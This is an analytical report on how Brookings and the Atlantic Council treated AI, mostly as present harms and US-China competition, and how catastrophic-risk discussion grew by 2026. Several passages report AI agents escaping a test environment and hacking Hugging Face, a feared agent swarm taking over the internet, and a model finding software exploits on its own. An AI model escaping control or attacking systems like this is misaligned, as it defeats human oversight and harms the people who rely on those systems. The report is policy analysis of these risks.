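# Why Brookings and the Atlantic Council treated AI as a matter of present harms and great-power competition

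## The two institutes and the dispute over which AI dangers matter

The Brookings Institution and the Atlantic Council are think tanks in Washington, D.C., that study public policy and try to get officials to use their findings. Neither is devoted to a single cause, and their scholars write about taxes, wars, trade, elections and technology. Both have published on artificial intelligence since the 2010s. At first sight, they treated it mostly as a source of present harms, such as discrimination and disinformation, or as an area of rivalry between the United States and China. They seem to have paid much less attention to the possibility that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe or escape human control, even after some of the best-known researchers in the field began ranking that risk with nuclear war.

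### Brookings

Brookings is the older and richer of the two. Robert S. Brookings and other government reformers set up the Institute for Government Research in 1916, and in 1927 it merged with an economics institute and a graduate school to form the present institution. Much of Brookings' *Our history* lists laws and programs that its scholars helped to write. One scholar drafted the bill behind the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921, and others advised the Senate on how to organize the Marshall Plan.

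Brookings describes its mission in *About us* as equipping "decisionmakers" with nonpartisan research in support of four goals: economic growth, opportunity for all, stronger democratic institutions, and peace and security. Since technology is not one of the four, a scholar there has good reason to study AI for its effects on jobs, democracy, or war.

Brookings is well funded. Its *Statement of Financial Position* (2025) lists total assets of $571.8 million at 30 June 2025, most of it in investments. Donors had restricted the use of $236.7 million of its $509.9 million in net assets. Its operating budget for 2024 was about $97.7 million, according to Impala's nonprofit database profile, *The Brookings Institution*.

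Brookings takes no official position on AI or any other subject. Its *Research independence and integrity policies* state that every publication represents its authors' conclusions alone, and that scholars have the final say on method and findings. Saying that Brookings treated AI as a matter of present harms is therefore shorthand for what many people separately chose to write. Brookings still has an agenda, because someone decides which centers to open, whom to hire and which grants to seek. The policies also require scholars to develop recommendations that are "relevant and actionable", which mildly steers their choice of subject as well as their style.

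Brookings spreads its work on AI across several centers, connected by an Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative. *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology* lists seven centers as deeply engaged. Five cover technology innovation, education, sustainable development, Africa, and regulation and markets. The other two are the Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology and the John L. Thornton China Center. None specializes in catastrophic risk, though the subject could plausibly fall within the Talbott Center's field. In January 2025 Brookings (2025) announced Elham Tabassi as the initiative's new director. She had been chief AI advisor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

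### The Atlantic Council

The Atlantic Council grew out of citizens' groups formed in the 1950s to build public support for the North Atlantic Treaty. On 24 July 1961, Secretary of State Dean Rusk called the groups' American representatives to a meeting at the State Department, which his predecessors Dean Acheson and Christian Herter also attended. Rogers and Kempe (2026) note in *Annual Report 2025/2026* that the Berlin crisis was then weeks from its peak. The groups then combined into one body, whose purpose, according to the Atlantic Council's *Since 1961*, is "advancing and advocating constructive US leadership in the world alongside friends and allies."

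The Atlantic Council openly supports American leadership and the Atlantic alliance, which is a fairly definite position, although its individual authors disagree with each other and sign their own work. *Our mission and values* grounds the Council's work in the "central role" of the Atlantic community. Concern about a new technology that might shift power toward Beijing fits this mission without any adjustment.

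The Atlantic Council is smaller than Brookings, with a budget of $66.7 million and revenue of $69.9 million in 2024, according to Impala's *Atlantic Council of the United States*. It is also more divided, with sixteen programs and centers according to its *Annual report 2022/2023* (2023). The Council added the GeoTech Center, the natural home for AI, during the pandemic, and soon afterwards launched a Global China Hub to pool its other centers' knowledge of China. It describes close relationships with governments and companies as central to its mission, under procedures meant to protect its intellectual independence.

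### Three descriptions of one danger

To frame a subject is to choose which problem to present it as, and therefore which remedies and experts seem relevant. Three framings matter here, and one example can illustrate them all: an AI model that reads a program's code and finds flaws an intruder could use to get in.

People who focus on present harms, the damage that AI systems already do or are about to do, ask who might be hurt this year, such as a hospital that loses its records to extortionists or a small firm with nobody to install security patches. The remedies are familiar, including liability, privacy law and a duty to report breaches, and the people to consult are lawyers, regulators and social scientists.

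An analyst of great-power competition, who sees world politics as a contest for advantage among major states, would regard the same model as an asset. American agencies could use it against Chinese networks, and Chinese agencies could attack American networks if they stole the model or built their own. The analyst therefore cares most about which country has the better model and for how long. This leads the analyst to favor export controls on chips, tighter security at the laboratories and more investment at home, and to see any American slowdown as helping China.

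Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale. Attackers might use a model that is good at breaking into computers to attack power grids and payment systems at once. Such a model is probably also good at escaping the computer that confines it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it had developed had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The remedies for catastrophic risk are testing before release, restricted access, outside inspection and, most drastically, slower development.

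A person can worry about the hospital, the Chinese agencies and the escaped agents at once. The dispute is about which should take priority, because hearings, research budgets and officials' patience are limited.

People often use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, but the two terms need separating. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington institute that works on defense and security, published a usable test in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), in which Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers rank crises by how well states can respond to them. Local and regional authorities can deal with emergencies and disasters. A catastrophe demands the highest level of state response, and its effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, with large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event overwhelms every state's ability to respond and ends in human extinction or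 the irreversible collapse of civilization.

On this scale, existential risk is the extreme end of catastrophic risk. Someone can dismiss talk of extinction as speculation and still take an AI-assisted biological attack very seriously, so an institute whose scholars never mention extinction may be working on catastrophic risk. Mocking extinction scenarios, however, does not count as attention to smaller catastrophes.

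### The public events

A few dates recur in any account of how Washington came to argue about this.

- 2014: The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how a machine much more capable than people might escape their control. In the same year Elon Musk called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that it could end the human race.
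- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had 100 million users within two months, a record that CNAS treat as the start of broad public awareness.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on extinction.
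- November 2023: Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, China among them, signed a declaration that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm.
- February 2025: France hosted a successor in Paris under the name AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance used it to speak for opportunity over safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration.
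- April 2026: Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, restricted its new Mythos model to people working in cybersecurity. Danger may not have been the only reason. The writer of the newsletter *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* thought it plausible that the sheer expense of running the model was also holding back its release.
- September 2026: The heads of four leading AI companies came out for slower development.

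The 2023 extinction statement reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It asks for no particular policy. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the aim was to make it easier to voice such concerns and to let people see how many others shared them. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, said that governments should face the risk to human existence while also grappling with immediate problems such as misinformation. So at least some of the people most worried about extinction thought governments could attend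 to present harms as well, though it is unclear whether there is enough attention for both.

### What the company leaders said in September 2026

These statements, which followed a tense week, were not promises to stop. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported on OpenAI's case against racing. An Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the threat to humanity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

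Then, on Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, which could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Second, the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could do catastrophic damage. He estimated that such a swarm might take over the internet in six to twelve months.

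He did not ask for a halt. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that somebody independent can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
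3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

The replies came within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would bring in evaluators on the same terms. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed working through. Altman later wrote in a post that pacing does not mean stopping and that progress would stay rapid, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be" (quoted in Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

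The only firm commitment was to let evaluators in, and it came from two companies. Musk and Hassabis endorsed a direction, but nobody specified a speed. Tabassi, speaking as Brookings' AI director, told Huamani and Chan that until the companies settled and published their measures, independent auditing would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled." David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for government, and said that otherwise the effort was a bid to capture the regulators or an election-season trick. Berkowitz also saw the threat of harsher rules from Congress as a motive. The statements are therefore good evidence of what the leaders were prepared to say in public, but weaker evidence of how large the danger is. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence of the danger because it was an actual event.

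Two parts of Amodei's position make it harder to say who was right early. First, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows, or projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Second, he says the 2023 pause proposal "made little sense back then" because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. A Brookings analyst who dismissed the pause letter in 2023 thus agreed, on that one remedy, with Amodei, who signed the extinction statement two months later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November 2026 with proposed principles for legislation.

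### The question

Brookings and the Atlantic Council had the staff and money to study almost any public problem, yet for a long time they gave little room to the risk of an AI catastrophe. Their scholars may have judged soundly that discrimination and Chinese competition were there to be studied, while catastrophe was conjecture. People trained as lawyers, economists and diplomats may also have seen in AI the problems they already knew how to handle. Donors may have shaped the agenda by paying for some kinds of AI research and leaving other kinds to specialist groups. Finally, the institutes may have wanted to be useful to officials, who tend to want advice they can act on before the next budget or election. These four explanations can overlap, and they are hard to separate because evidence for one is often evidence for another.

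All four explanations also assume that the institutes sidelined catastrophic risk, but it is not clear how far they did. By 14 September 2026 the Atlantic Council had published experts on the danger to the human race in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), and Brookings scholars took up the same subject that month in *Is the AI existential threat real* (2026). If the institutes had been publishing such work for years, there is much less to explain. Their publication records need to be checked before any of the four explanations is considered.

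## What Brookings published on AI, from the 2010s to 2026

### Before ChatGPT

In April 2018, Brookings published *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*, a broad early account of AI by Darrell West and John Allen. They wrote for policymakers who had mostly not thought about the subject. In a survey the year before, only 17 percent of 1,500 senior American business leaders said they were familiar with AI. West ran the Governance Studies program at Brookings. Allen was the institution's president, and a paper by its president is about as close as Brookings gets to an official position.

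West and Allen wrote that "AI is not a futuristic vision" and described where people already used it. Several of their examples involved problems. Chicago had scored 400,000 people who had been arrested on their risk of committing future crimes, using a scale from 0 to 500, and critics feared that such tools unfairly targeted people of color. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona a month before the paper appeared. Chinese police were merging video, purchases and travel records into one database. West and Allen weighed these problems against large expected gains, including an accounting firm's estimate that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030.

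They made nine recommendations. The first seven dealt with access to data, research money, education, a federal advisory committee, state and local officials, broad principles for regulation, and complaints about bias. The eighth was to "maintain mechanisms for human oversight and control", and the ninth was to penalize malicious AI behavior and promote cybersecurity. Anyone worried about losing control of advanced AI could endorse the eighth. But neither the recommendations nor the survey of sectors discusses a machine more capable than people, although Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out four years earlier.

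West and Allen came closest to discussing catastrophic risk in their pages on war. They expected commanders to hand some key decisions to AI systems because the side that decides fastest generally wins. They called the combination of this faster decision-making and lethal autonomous weapons "hyperwar", fighting at a speed no human staff can match. They took this as a reason to prepare, though a safety researcher would probably read it as a description of how people lose control. West and Allen wrote that China and Russia were much less caught up in the ethical debate, and that where Western countries chose to keep humans in the loop would determine whether they could compete. Testimony prepared for the Joint Economic Committee of Congress and published by Brookings (2018) the same month likewise called for more federal support for AI and warned against falling behind competitors.

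Brookings then asked scholars across the institution to examine how AI was affecting their own fields, in a 2018 and 2019 essay series called *A Blueprint for the Future of AI*. Topics included the risks of algorithms that assign pupils to schools and automation's uneven effects across regions. In his introduction to the series, also titled *A blueprint for the future of AI*, Allen grouped AI with gene editing and quantum computing and predicted far-reaching effects on work, security and politics. Because each scholar started from an existing field, the series was likely to miss dangers that fell outside all of them.

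Brookings scholars were willing to look ahead in their work on jobs. Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019), in *Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, used government and private data on some 800 occupations to trace automation from 1980 to 2016 and project it to 2030. They also proposed responses for national, state and local government. Their projection was speculative too, but it extended past data, and nobody had comparable data on AI catastrophes.

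The initiative that coordinates this research described its purpose in much the same terms in its mission statement, which survives in AllSides' *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative* (2020). The initiative conceded that the capabilities and implications of many new technologies were "still largely unknown," and it wanted economic and national security, transparency, fairness and inclusion to inform the rules. West also led a separate series, Brookings' *AI Governance*, in which scholars from inside and outside the institution were to identify governance problems and propose remedies.

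West had heard the argument about extreme risk and rejected it. In an undated question-and-answer session on Reddit, somebody asked whether Elon Musk was right to be afraid of AI. Writing as RealDarrellWest, he answered yes, but for different reasons. He described the risk as "not human enslavement but basic threats to fairness, bias, transparency, and human safety." The reply deserves limited weight because it was offhand, the questioner had not mentioned enslavement, and "human safety" could cover a great deal. Still, it is a rare case of a senior Brookings scholar openly ranking the two kinds of danger. West and Allen also wrote a book on AI policy, *Turning Point*, and discussed it in Brookings' *John Allen and Darrell West discuss artificial intelligence on The Lawfare Podcast*.

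On 5 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, Brookings' Center for Technology Innovation held an event on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding document with five principles for building and using AI. In the invitation, Brookings (2022) focused on civil and human rights abuses and asked whether the blueprint would lead Congress to act. The speakers came from the White House science office, think tanks and social justice organizations.

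### Anton Korinek

The clearest exception from these years is the work of Anton Korinek, an economics professor and a nonresident fellow in Brookings' Economic Studies program. In 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released, he and Avital Balwit published *Aligned with Whom?*, a paper on the alignment problem, or how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. They asked whose goals those should be.

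Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, which is whether an AI system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, which concerns the system's effects on everyone else. If a company's program succeeds in keeping people scrolling but makes them miserable, it is directly aligned and socially misaligned, and better engineering would only increase the harm. Failures of direct alignment call for more robust technical work. Social misalignment usually comes from a conflict between the operator's interests and the public's, so it needs rules for the people who build and run AI and for the systems themselves.

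This was an economist's approach to the subject, since economists call harm to third parties an externality. It also makes present harms harder to separate from catastrophic risk, because a biased hiring tool and an uncontrollable future system can both be failures of alignment. Korinek also wanted a dedicated AI agency. He said in September 2023 that he had been arguing for one for more than two years, so by his account he began well before ChatGPT was released.

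### 2023

Brookings' technology scholars took up generative AI, which produces text and images, in the spring of 2023. *Around the halls* gathered their views a week after industry leaders told Congress they were open to regulation. Its introduction highlighted the labor market, the use of copyrighted material in training, and the shape of government rules. That year Sanjay Patnaik, director of the Center on Regulation and Markets, also launched an AI Policy Idea Incubator, which Brookings described as a way to close the information gap between AI developers and their regulators.

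On 19 July 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement, the AI initiative held a webinar on world politics. The transcript, Brookings' *The geopolitics of generative AI* (2023), opens with Jessica Brandt, the initiative's policy director, asking about the state of generative AI in China. Samm Sacks of Yale Law School first remarked on how much of the debate was framed around geopolitics, and hoped the panel would also get to questions that "have nothing to do with China". Sacks then answered that people generally put China two or three years behind the United States. American limits on advanced chips were holding Chinese companies back, Sacks said, and so was censorship, because the Communist Party wanted to control what the models wrote.

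Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, explained that the European Union's draft AI Act sorted uses of AI by how much they could hurt a person. A program that helped decide whether someone lost their freedom or benefits was high risk, while a customer service program was low risk. ChatGPT had disrupted this approach, and the Parliament had added foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Schaake warned that the law should be ready for whatever came after generative AI.

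Chris Meserole, who directed the Brookings initiative, described two American conversations about AI that were about to converge. One was about commercial and consumer uses, where he thought Congress might manage modest steps such as labels on AI-generated political images and some certification that companies had tested their systems. The other was about strategy toward China. Catastrophic risk has no obvious place in either conversation, although the testing would be useful for addressing it, and neither Sacks nor Schaake raised it in their opening statements. Meserole's omission is more significant than a trade specialist's would be, because he led AI work at Brookings and was describing the debate in Washington.

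### The webinar on frontier AI

Eight weeks later the Economic Studies program held a very different event, transcribed in Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Ben Harris, the program's vice president and director, opened it on 14 September by warning that criminals could misuse frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, for violence on an unprecedented scale, and that accidents "could spiral out of control". He added, "We cannot afford to ignore or downplay these risks." Patnaik, who spoke next, introduced the event as part of three years of work on AI and emerging technologies, and stressed regulation and economic effects.

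Korinek moderated and was open about his own view. He and the keynote speaker, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had signed the extinction statement. Korinek argued roughly that people dominate the planet because they are its most intelligent species, so AI systems will gain power as they gain intelligence. The more powerful they are, the more damage people can do by misusing them, and the more damage they will do if they work in ways nobody intended. Leading researchers do not know when this will become serious, but many are worried, so he thought governments should prepare now. The argument is weakest on timing, because uncertainty about when a danger will arrive is a reason to prepare for it but does not settle how much attention to take away from present problems. Korinek himself said regulation could entrench the biggest companies and weaken America's competitive position.

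Lieu refused to choose between dangers. He divided the AI that should worry a legislator into three groups:

- AI that "can destroy the world", such as a system able to launch nuclear weapons by itself, or a language model that helps terrorists make a pandemic virus;
- AI that can kill people one at a time, such as a faulty self-driving car;
- AI that kills nobody but does widespread harm, such as biased facial recognition or credit scoring.

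Lieu had a bill to keep humans in control of nuclear launches and another on facial recognition, which had taken him over two years. That experience convinced him that Congress could not legislate for each use of AI separately, and he proposed an expert commission to advise on what to regulate. When Korinek suggested making companies register their most advanced systems, Lieu was lukewarm. He thought so few companies could afford to train one that the government already knew who they were.

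Gillian Hadfield, a lawyer and economist at the University of Toronto, disagreed with him about that. People can know who builds a model without knowing what is in it, and she said the public knew things about GPT-3 that it did not know about its successors. Under her proposal, nobody could sell, buy or use a very large model until its developer had registered it with a national agency and disclosed its size, training data, known capabilities and test results. The agency could later add licenses, and it could refuse to register a developer that supplied banned users. She also wanted large data centers to register, because a government that knows where the chips are can deny them to a criminal group. She said she worried more about the collapse of systems society depends on than about extinction.

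Dan Hendrycks, who had organized the extinction statement, gave the fullest account of catastrophe. He listed malicious use, accidents, races between developers, and rogue AI systems with goals of their own. He ranked malicious use and racing above the other two for the next few years, which makes his position much less exotic than "human enslavement". He spent longest on the races, in which each company would like to be more careful but cuts corners because it believes a less scrupulous rival will get ahead if it slows down. Businesses then hand more and more decisions to AI, because the ones that hold back lose to the ones that do not. Eventually events move too fast for people to follow and human control becomes nominal, even though no machine has schemed against anybody.

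Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the proposed remedies would do more harm than the dangers they were meant to prevent. He warned that they could lead to "an all-out war on computation," with licensing, tracking of chips, limits on open-source models and even surveillance of researchers. He argued that worldwide controls of that kind would themselves be a real existential risk, while the danger from AI was hypothetical. He also doubted that they could work, because China had 227 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States 118, and nobody had explained how to make other countries comply. Hadfield's register falls far short of a world government, so part of this criticism doesn't apply to her proposal. The point about compliance is harder to answer, and Hendrycks had offered only the hope that China's interest in AI standards left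 room to cooperate.

Within four months of the extinction statement, Brookings had held a public discussion of catastrophic risk that was largely sympathetic to the concern. Korinek called it "perhaps one of the most important topics of our lifetime" and observed that most participants in the call had signed the statement. Thierer took part as a critic but was outnumbered.

### From 2025 to the summer of 2026

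Brookings' everyday output showed no comparable shift over the following years. Three consecutive entries in its *AI innovations and future capabilities*, from July to September 2025, covered chatbots replacing human connection (Isabelle Hau and Rebecca Winthrop), an AI ecosystem that works for people and the planet (Jacob Taylor and three co-authors), and whether to have an AI companion (West). Mark MacCarthy wrote about extreme risk that year in *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, but he wanted officials to spend most of their time on more urgent dangers. A March 2026 copy of Brookings' topic page, *Artificial Intelligence*, opens with an article by West on dynamic pricing, which means changing a price according to demand or the customer.

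In July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Brookings authors were asking for more regulation. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, David Beier and Mark MacCarthy (2026) complained that leaders had swung between promoting AI, leaving companies to regulate themselves, and demanding strict approval before release. They wanted rules that were international in scope and preserved human decision-making, and they urged haste mainly because many Americans did not trust AI. Korinek helped to organize an open letter, which was not a Brookings project, asking for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI. More than 200 people signed it, over half of them economists and more than a dozen of them Nobel laureates, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026).

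### September 2026

Brookings' output changed abruptly in September, just after news coverage of AI did. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, said the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Amodei's essay on slowing down followed within days. *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) described fears of extinction as "surging" by 15 September.

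That month Governance Studies, West's program, released *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*, a collection by scholars from across Brookings that takes about half an hour to read. The title leaves both questions open, but according to its short description, the collection covers the regulatory actions "necessary" to prevent the risks, so Brookings was presenting the subject as one for regulators. The title and description don't show how many contributors believe the threat is real. The collection is good evidence that the subject had moved beyond Korinek's work in Economic Studies, but not that the contributors shared a view.

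Brookings released two podcasts at about the same time. West, who had dismissed on Reddit the idea of AI enslaving humans, hosted *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them*, with Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and the political scholar Bill Galston. In *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Thomas Wright questioned Elham Tabassi, the head of Brookings' AI initiative, and Kyle Chan about runaway AI, regulation and the race with China. In the blurb, Brookings asks whether existential fears are "overshadowing immediate threats". Brookings thus introduced even discussions of extinction in terms of rivalry and present harms.

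Wheeler also wrote two articles about who should supervise the companies. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* examined how to make laboratories decide in the public interest. In October, after President Trump announced an AI accord with the companies, Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord left them free to define their own oversight. That objection applies equally to privacy or prices, so it doesn't depend on any opinion about extinction.

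### How far "sidelined" fits

A rough count gives some sense of proportion. The table sorts twenty Brookings publications and events by main subject.

| Period | Everyday effects and general regulation | Rivalry among states | Catastrophic risk or control of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 3 (overview by West and Allen, Blueprint series, jobs report) | 1 (testimony to Congress) | 0 |
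| 2022 | 1 (AI Bill of Rights event) | 0 | 1 (Korinek and Balwit) |
| 2023 | 1 (technology scholars' round-up) | 1 (July webinar) | 1 (September webinar) |
| 2025 | 3 (two on AI companionship, one on the AI ecosystem) | 0 | 1 (MacCarthy) |
| January–August 2026 | 2 (dynamic pricing, federal law) | 0 | 0 |
| September–October 2026 | 0 | 0 | 5 (collection, two podcasts, two articles by Wheeler) |

Three of the fifteen items from before September 2026 are about catastrophic risk, and Korinek contributed to two of them. The true share was probably lower, because the sample favors work that bears on the dispute over risk. Brookings also published far more on AI than the sample includes, and the sample has nothing from 2020, 2021 or 2024. The Blueprint series counts once although it contains many essays. Some of the sorting is debatable. The podcast on slowing down could go under rivalry, and West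 and Allen's pages on hyperwar certainly could. The sample is too small for a meaningful percentage, but the jump in September 2026 is too large to be explained by sorting.

"Sidelined" fairly describes how the centers that produced most of Brookings's work on technology and governance up to the summer of 2026 treated AI alignment and related risks. The president's overview of AI, the initiative's mission statement and the July 2023 map of the American debate all focused on other subjects. The word fits Economic Studies poorly, because its director told an audience in 2023 that the risks were too serious to play down, and one of its fellows was writing about alignment before ChatGPT was widely known in Washington.

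The word also suggests that somebody pushed the subject aside, and there is no sign of that in the published work. Brookings published Korinek's paper, hosted his webinar and gave him a platform for his proposed agency. For most of the period, few colleagues seem to have wanted to join him, and Brookings did not build a program around the subject.

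## What the Atlantic Council published on AI, from the 2010s to 2026

The Atlantic Council's record on AI is easier to follow than that of Brookings, which is scattered because many scholars there separately chose what to write. The Council has twice used a commission to bring together its thinking on new technology, and its president, Frederick Kempe, gives his view of the world in a regular column, Inflection Points. In November 2025 Kempe urged the United States to win the AI race. By September 2026 he was asking Washington and Beijing to rethink how they run it.

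### Two commissions

The first commission, on the geopolitical effects of new technologies, ran from 2021 to 2023. The Atlantic Council (2025) later summed up its focus as American leadership in technology, resilient supply chains and global health security. The first commission's 2021 report recommended career and technical programs and community colleges as additional ways to prepare workers for AI, according to the second commission's report, *US leadership in the age of AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026).

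The interest in health security shows that the Council was willing to study disasters that overwhelm governments, such as the pandemic under way in 2021. AI had caused no comparable disaster, and none of the three areas of focus leads naturally to the question of whether people could lose control of an advanced system. The commission was still at work when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Council convened its next commission about two years after this one finished.

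The second commission, launched on 5 November 2025, dealt with AI alone. The Council called it a flagship initiative that built on its earlier work on "the geopolitics of artificial intelligence", which suggests how the Council saw its own record. The commissioners were to study six parts of American competitiveness: innovation, talent, energy, supply chains, alliances, and the government's adoption and oversight of AI. Of these topics, only oversight has an obvious place for safety, and it shared a heading with adoption.

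Four members of Congress, two from each party, were honorary co-chairs. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, looked forward to "ultimately ensuring we beat China in the global technological race." Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wanted an AI future that "serves humanity" but did not say what might prevent that.

### Kempe on the race, November 2025

Six days after the commission's launch, Kempe, who sat on it, explained its purpose in the Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*. Presidents Trump and Xi had just met and agreed on a trade truce. Kempe thought coverage of the meeting had missed something far more important, the contest between their countries over AI, which he called the most consequential technological race since the start of the nuclear age. He argued that the United States had to compete because the winner's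 values would set the world's norms on everything from online commerce to autonomous warfare.

Kempe worried about China's organization. Beijing directs private companies to build AI into surveillance, factories and the armed forces under a single state strategy. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, senior director of the Council's technology programs, told him that this gave China an advantage in spreading AI across its economy. American companies had more freedom to invent, but Washington struggled to coordinate them with each other or with the universities. Kempe also quoted Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who predicted that China would win. Huang had a commercial interest in the subject, since Trump had announced a week earlier that he would keep two of Nvidia's chips out of China.

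Kempe devoted only one short sentence to danger from the technology itself. He compared the AI race with the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, and wrote that both had the potential for great good and "catastrophic harm". He then said the comparison was misleading because the wartime project was secret, centralized and run by the government, whereas private companies had built today's AI. He concluded that governments had to work well with the companies to win, rather than that governments were badly placed to stop a dangerous project. He treated losing the race as the disaster to avoid, because AI could then become a tool of autocratic control.

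### Mythos, April 2026

Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model prompted a column by Kempe, *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning of our time*, which the Atlantic Council published on 30 April 2026. The column described reports that the model could by itself find and exploit thousands of unknown software flaws in systems that banks, internet services and water treatment plants depended on. Central bankers and other financial leaders who visited the Council that month, during the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, had privately raised Mythos as often as slow growth, energy prices or debt. A senior American official had also told Kempe that OpenAI and Google were not far behind.

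He ranked Mythos above a war because wars are familiar. Analysts know roughly what deters an enemy and how fighting escalates, and they can work from what they know. Kempe thought nobody had an equivalent for AI, and he told readers not to believe anyone who claimed that governments were prepared. He named four "generational risks":

- the weaponization of biology;
- synthetic media that make it hard to know what is true;
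- the concentration of power in a few countries or companies;
- the displacement of workers faster than societies can adapt.

Weaponized biology is a catastrophic risk, while synthetic media and lost jobs are the kind of present or approaching harms that Brookings scholars had studied for years. Kempe did not rank either kind above the other.

He then asked whether the United States and its partners should treat AI as a race to win whatever the consequences, or as a force that needs new rules, international cooperation and perhaps new institutions. The rest of the column strongly suggests that he favored the second approach. After the Industrial Revolution, he wrote, it took decades and two world wars to build a stable international order, and AI might not allow that much time. Meanwhile, markets were rewarding speed and scale over coordination.

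Kempe's views had changed considerably in five and a half months, but more about the race than about where the danger came from. He feared what "super-empowered evildoers" might do with AI. His column didn't mention the possibility of a system acting against everyone's wishes, including its developer's. He also expected whoever used such capabilities first to gain the advantage in cyberspace and on the battlefield, which is a reason to race.

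Kempe may not have carried the warning over at once into his writing on China. In mid-May, as Trump and Xi prepared to say friendly things about each other, he published *The myth of US-China stability*. In its two-sentence description of the column, the Atlantic Council wrote about mistrust between Washington and Beijing and didn't mention AI. This is only weak evidence, since such a short description can leave out a great deal.

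### The commission's report, June 2026

The commission reported on 1 June 2026. Council staff and contributors wrote the ten chapters, and the commissioners, who came mostly from technology companies, reached the findings jointly. The co-chairs counted about eighteen frontier models released by leading laboratories during the commission's eight months of work. They thought Mythos and similar models were perhaps the most consequential development of that period.

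The Atlantic Council (2026) summarized the report as seven imperatives, beginning with the claim that competitiveness requires public trust and optimism. In the passage on trust, the commission argued that the United States cannot compete effectively if Americans see AI mainly as something that threatens jobs, hurts children, raises energy bills, strains the environment and makes possible "existential risks such as catastrophic or uncontrolled forms of warfare".

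The commission called these concerns real and asked policymakers to respond to them, but the passage is about how such concerns affect competitiveness. The commissioners mentioned such a war in the same sentence as electricity bills, and didn't consider how likely it is or what would make it less likely.

They were alarmed about trust because Americans had expressed wariness of AI in polls. According to a Stanford University report that the commission cited, around four in five people in China, Indonesia and Thailand were excited about AI products, compared with 38 percent of Americans. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 60 percent of Americans distrusted AI somewhat or fully.

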